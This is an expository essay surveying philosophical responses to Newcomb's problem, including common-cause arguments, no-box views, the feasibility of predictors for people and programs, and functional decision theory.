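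Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, explains how a rational person could end up taking one box. To *bind* yourself is to turn your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a new decision. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can do this before the prediction should bind themselves to one-boxing. They would then take one box without ever *deciding* to. This could reconcile the two halves of Burgess's advice, since the second half would apply only to people who still have a decision to make. However, people may not be able to bind themselves.

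Burgess's boy scout remark might suggest that even people who have never heard of the game should prepare for it just in case. Schwarz objects with Newcomb's Revenge, a case in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new game, but people disposed to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those disposed to take both get $1,001,000. Without some idea of which demon is more likely, nobody can tell which disposition is better preparation. One reader replied that people often reward others for seeming trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about things like integrity and reputation, so their choices may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Burgess's first-stage advice is therefore most convincing for people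 who have reason to expect the predictor from the original problem.

### Using the common cause to defend one-boxing

Other philosophers start from a common cause, as Burgess does, but conclude that one-boxing is rational even after the prediction is made. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, and should also drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle. He uses reflexive decision models, which represent how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions. In his account the common cause is the person's decision, which they have already made when the predictor examines them. The decision causes both the prediction and the act, so the million is one of its effects. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, deciding to one-box would have an expected value of $900,000 and deciding to two-box $101,000, even by causal standards.

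This means that someone can have decided before ever considering the question. Spohn admits that this "sounds strange", but thinks reflection often reveals a decision the person had already made. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the strangeness by treating the decision as a process that runs from the predictor's interview to the final choice. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, which is how the predictor can foresee the final choice.

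Their analogy is a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who plans to leave it out will swing badly from the start. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons that the follow-through can't affect a ball already in the air, so he stops short every time and keeps hitting bad shots. In the same way, they say, a person who plans to switch to two boxes will show signs of it in the interview. They agree that two-boxing is right for a friend who stands in for a sick contestant, since nobody has predicted the friend's choice.

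The analogy supports making a lasting commitment, which Burgess also recommends in the first stage, but it doesn't show that the final act helps bring about the million. If the injured golfer swung fully intending to follow through, but found after hitting the ball that they could stop, stopping would protect their shoulder and the ball would fly just as far. Viger and colleagues would say that such a change of mind conflicts with the person's psychological history and is therefore irrational. But the chooser has wanted as much money as possible all along, and taking another $1,000 is consistent with that.

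The disagreement also concerns what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Viger and colleagues deny that a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. They say that her earlier state of mind would have had to differ, so the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. This is a *backtracking* counterfactual, which reasons from a different choice to a different past. Causal theorists hold the past fixed because they want to know what the choice would bring about. Backtracking can correctly describe what a choice would indicate about the past without settling whether that is a reason to make the choice.

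In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) objects that Spohn, like Viger and colleagues, contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Neal's version of the problem gives choosers plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal considers this essential because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. Burgess separates the two stages for the same reason.

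The objection is stronger against Spohn, who says the decision already exists when the predictor examines the person. Viger and colleagues expect choosers to change their minds, perhaps several times, and claim only that the predictor can usually foresee the result. But foreseeing a change of mind does not make the change a cause of the prediction. Neal's point is also a problem for Burgess, because people who can reconsider after the scan can abandon a commitment they made before it, and Burgess's argument for two-boxing gives them a reason to do so. A contract with a friend would be more likely to survive second thoughts than a private resolution.

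## Whether such a predictor is possible, for people and for programs

Burgess's advice is of little use if nobody could be in the situation it addresses. Some philosophers hold a *no-box view*, on which Newcomb's problem is ill-formed or incoherent and so has no right answer. In his 2012 paper, Burgess opposes versions of this view from Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson, from Slezak, and from the logician Graham Priest. The idea of a common cause suggests a reply to them, because the predictor could base its prediction on that cause instead of on the choice itself.

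### A hidden regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. Their argument concerns what the chooser has to believe:

1. Suppose the chooser sees the two boxes but doesn't believe that the contents depend on a prediction. They have no reason to leave $1,000 behind, so they should obviously take both. This is not yet Newcomb's problem.
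2. The chooser must therefore believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes they will take. But in which circumstances? It can't be those of step 1, where the answer is trivially two.
3. The belief must be about how many boxes they will take *when they believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes they will take*. This longer phrase ends in the same words, so the same question comes up again, and so on without end.
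4. The only way to stop is to let "how many boxes they will take" simply mean "two". The chooser then believes that the opaque box is empty, and two-boxing is trivially right again.

A full description of the chooser's situation would therefore be infinitely long. Maitzen and Wilson think this holds however accurate the predictor is and whatever it bases its predictions on.

A common cause lets someone describe what the predictor does without mentioning the choice. Suppose a machine checks each chooser's brain for a particular pattern and fills the opaque box if it finds one. The chooser knows that 45 of the last 50 one-boxers got the million, and only 5 of the last 50 two-boxers did. These facts are about a machine and other people. To apply them to their own case, the chooser only has to assume that they are probably like those people.

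Maitzen and Wilson would ask which problem those other people faced. They raise the same question about smoking. The philosopher Terence Horgan, a one-boxer, would give up smoking only if the gene made people tend to smoke "when confronted with the present decision problem". Maitzen and Wilson object that describing "the present decision problem" in full restarts the regress. But people can refer to a situation without describing all of it. A card that reads "a machine has predicted what readers of this card will do" refers to itself, yet it is short and easy to follow.

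Maitzen and Wilson's other argument is that the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined if the chooser is certain not to one-box. They think a rational chooser would be certain of this unless he or she already accepted that one-boxing makes the million likely, which the chooser can't accept until the probability is defined. This shows that leaving one-boxing open and thinking it makes the million likely depend on each other, but not that either has to come first. Someone who hasn't decided can do both at once.

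Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the same kind of regress arises between agents who predict each other, but two agents in matching positions can end it by expecting to reach the same conclusion. Newcomb's problem is simpler because the predictor follows a fixed rule that the chooser knows.

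### Paradox or dilemma

Slezak thinks the regress is a symptom of a paradox that people can understand perfectly well. He takes up a late remark by Jeffrey, who compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, which climbs all the way round and arrives back where it started. Slezak calls the problem a cognitive illusion. In his view the predictor only reflects the chooser's own decision back at them, so that they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against themselves. He sets out the paradox like this:

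- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.
- So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

This has the same form as the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

The contradiction requires a perfect predictor and a chooser who is determined to defy it. Newcomb's chooser only wants money, and defying a prediction of two-boxing means taking one box and getting nothing. There is no contradiction if the chooser takes both boxes whatever the prediction was, or if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Slezak's formula better fits a game by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which Neal describes. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or buy neither, and the seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not buy, so the buyer wants to do something the seller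 didn't expect.

Slezak also objects to looking for any causal story. He thinks the puzzle depends on an occult link between the choice and the contents of the opaque box, so anyone who explains the link has changed the puzzle. But he also proposes a way to build the predictor. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the *readiness potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to move. A computer could use this signal to fill the box or leave it empty just before the subject consciously chooses.

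In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, the only paper PhilArchive lists as citing Burgess (2012), Slezak (2013) again proposes an electrode experiment, which he considers easy to carry out. He argues that it supports his analysis against attempts to give the problem an ordinary causal explanation. But the experiment seems to help Burgess. The computer would respond to brain activity that also leads to the choice, so that activity would be a common cause of the computer's response and the choice. If the device worked, it would show that the problem can have an ordinary causal structure.

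An experiment that uses readiness potentials to predict people's choices might not work. Maoz et al. (2019) found readiness potentials when people made arbitrary choices, but not when they deliberated about which charity should receive a donation. Neal's simpler objection is that the experiment would give choosers less than half a second to think after the prediction.

Priest thinks the problem is meaningful. In a 2002 paper, "Rational Dilemmas", he argues that the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing both succeed, so rationality requires a person to do two incompatible things. A common cause explains how the predictor could succeed, but Priest can accept that explanation and still think both arguments are sound. So to answer him, Burgess also needs his claim that expected outcomes based on evidence the chooser doesn't yet have should not guide the choice.

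### Predicting people from statistics

A predictor may not need a brain scan. Neal, who does not discuss Burgess, describes a predictor who sorts people into categories and relies on how often people in each category take one box. One category might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Some of these traits may influence the choice, while others, such as height, may only correlate with things that do.

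Neal gives an example with two categories. One contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members would one-box. The other contains 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members would one-box. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it can instead predict one-boxing for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger category. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

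The predictor would have to learn how people choose when they think the money is real. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that stages fake trials and pays people to pose as past participants. It then adjusts the accuracy it advertises until people's choices let it achieve that accuracy. This would be expensive and unethical, but it would require no new technology.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that such a predictor is possible. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70 per cent of the choices correctly from those answers. Neal thinks this figure probably overstates how well such a rule could predict, since they picked the rule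 using the same 40 people. The prizes were also worth only about a dollar.

The choice must also still be evidence for the person making it, which is a harder requirement. Neal illustrates this with a story from Viger and colleagues, in which an oracle asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so EDT and CDT agree. The predictor can avoid this by keeping its categories secret or by using traits that people don't know they have. Even so, a chooser who thinks of what seems an unusually clever argument may doubt that the published accuracy applies to them.

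Neal argues through a series of cases that people should take both boxes in these scenarios. The first is the smoker in Fisher's hypothesis, with a lesion in place of the gene. An evidentialist can use a tickle defence to agree that this person may as well smoke, because the desire to smoke already reveals the lesion. Neal therefore imagines that everybody wants to smoke equally strongly, and that the lesion instead affects which decision theory people follow. Only the decision now reveals the lesion, but Neal thinks it would still be a mistake to give up smoking.

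In the next case, the predictor treats everyone in a town alike, filling every opaque box if most people would one-box and leaving every opaque box empty otherwise. Suppose people know that 80 per cent of the town would make the same choice, but not which choice. Anyone who takes one box then has evidence that most people would do the same, and therefore that the opaque box contains the million. Yet two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same town.

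According to Neal, predicting by category only makes the causes more complicated. A chooser's upbringing, education and reading may have influenced both the choice and the data behind the prediction. Nobody could list all the possible connections, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each one. Neal suspects that people one-box partly because the causes are too complicated to picture.

The evidentialist Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. He thinks that finding out about the cause changes the problem, because the act is evidence of the contents only until the chooser finds out. Two-boxing could then be right for every chooser who knows the cause and wrong for one who doesn't. Neal's cases don't refute this, but they show where an evidentialist has to disagree with common sense. Neal suggests concentrating on the case of the lesion that affects people's decision theory, since it is simpler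 than Newcomb's problem and raises the same disagreement.

### When prediction requires a copy

Neal doubts that a predictor relying on statistics could ever be right 99.99 per cent of the time. A person's choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail to foresee such things. Simulating human beings this accurately may be impossible, since quantum physics rules out perfect copies and small errors could change the decision.

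If it were possible, CDT would give different advice. Neal assumes *functionalism*, roughly the view that anything that works the way a mind works is a mind. A detailed simulation would then be conscious and would seem to itself to be the real chooser. Someone deliberating about the boxes could not tell which of the two they were:

- If they are the real chooser, one-boxing loses them $1,000.
- If they are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real chooser's box.

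If the chooser is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. This assumes that the simulation cares what happens to the real person. Neal finds it hard to see how it could not, since it has the same thoughts and can't be sure which of them it is. Anyone who rejects functionalism can be certain of not being the simulation, and Neal would then treat the case like prediction by category.

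In Burgess's terms, the simulation is in the first stage, because the predictor is still gathering information, and the real chooser is in the second. The chooser doesn't know which stage they are in, like a person whom the predictor might scan in their sleep. By the same arithmetic, one-boxing is worthwhile if the chance of being the simulation is more than about 0.1 per cent. Here the act itself can affect the contents of the opaque box, so the chooser doesn't need a commitment that they would keep even if they reconsidered.

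### Designing the chooser

Most of the obstacles to copying a person do not apply to a computer program. Neal points out that a predictor could duplicate a program running in an artificial environment, run the duplicate on a faster computer and predict the program's choice perfectly. Neal leaves open whether the right decision for such a program is the same as for a person.

Burgess's two stages suggest what a program's designer should do, although this is an inference from his advice to people. A designer who settles the program before the predictor inspects it is acting in the first stage. The design causes both the prediction and the choice, so even a causal theorist should count its effect on the prediction. If the predictor reads programs perfectly, a one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000, so the designer has reason to build the one-boxing program.

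Designers also avoid the difficulty that the toxin puzzle raises for people, which is intending to do something that they will later have no reason to do. They only have to write a program that will do it and can't reconsider.

A program that can rewrite itself is a different matter. Suppose such a program follows CDT, wants as much money as possible, and first hears about Newcomb's problem on Tuesday. If the predictor will read its code on Wednesday, the program should turn itself into a one-boxer, because the change will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. If the predictor read its code on Monday and has already filled the box or left it empty, the change would only lose it $1,000. The program should therefore remain a two-boxer, and a predictor who foresaw this on Monday will have left the box empty.

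| Agent | Predictor reads the code on Monday | Predictor reads the code on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Built to one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Causal agent that can revise itself on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The causal agent follows Burgess's advice correctly in both columns. It does badly in the Monday column because its designer did not prepare it. But a program that always takes one box is a crude remedy, since it would also give up $1,000 when nobody had made a prediction.

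Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed a more general rule, *functional decision theory* (FDT). An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and considers what would happen if that procedure gave a different output everywhere it is used. FDT resembles timeless decision theory, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises as choosing as though one controlled a logical output. An accurate predictor's model of the agent contains the agent's own procedure, so if the procedure outputs one-boxing, the model does too, and the opaque box contains the million. The agent therefore takes one box in both of Burgess's stages, without having committed to it beforehand or revised its code.

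Such a prediction does not require causes to work backwards. Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Their shared design is a common cause, so Burgess and a supporter of FDT could agree on how the prediction came about. They would disagree about whether the agent should hold the predictor's finished calculation fixed, as causal theorists do, or treat it as varying with the agent's decision, as supporters of FDT do.

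Neal argues that FDT adds little for human choosers. A predictor that uses categories does not run the chooser's decision procedure. If FDT therefore implies two-boxing, its followers do no better than causal theorists. If it implies one-boxing, they must suppose that their decision varies with the decisions of the past participants whose data the predictor used, which Neal finds extravagant. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation, CDT already implies one-boxing. FDT would make a difference only if the predictor used a model that is very accurate but not conscious, and Neal is unsure whether such a model of a person could exist.

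For programs, that middle ground is easier to find. A predictor could work out what a simple program will do by reading its code, without running it. The program could not then be a copy that the predictor is running, so Neal's argument would give a causal agent no reason to one-box. FDT would still imply one-boxing, because the predictor's reasoning about the code depends on what the code outputs.

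By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box even if both were transparent, as Neal notes. An agent that follows their advice would see both the million and the $1,000 and leave the $1,000 behind, which many people find hard to accept. A designer could still prefer to build that agent if the predictor puts the million in the box only for programs that would leave the $1,000.
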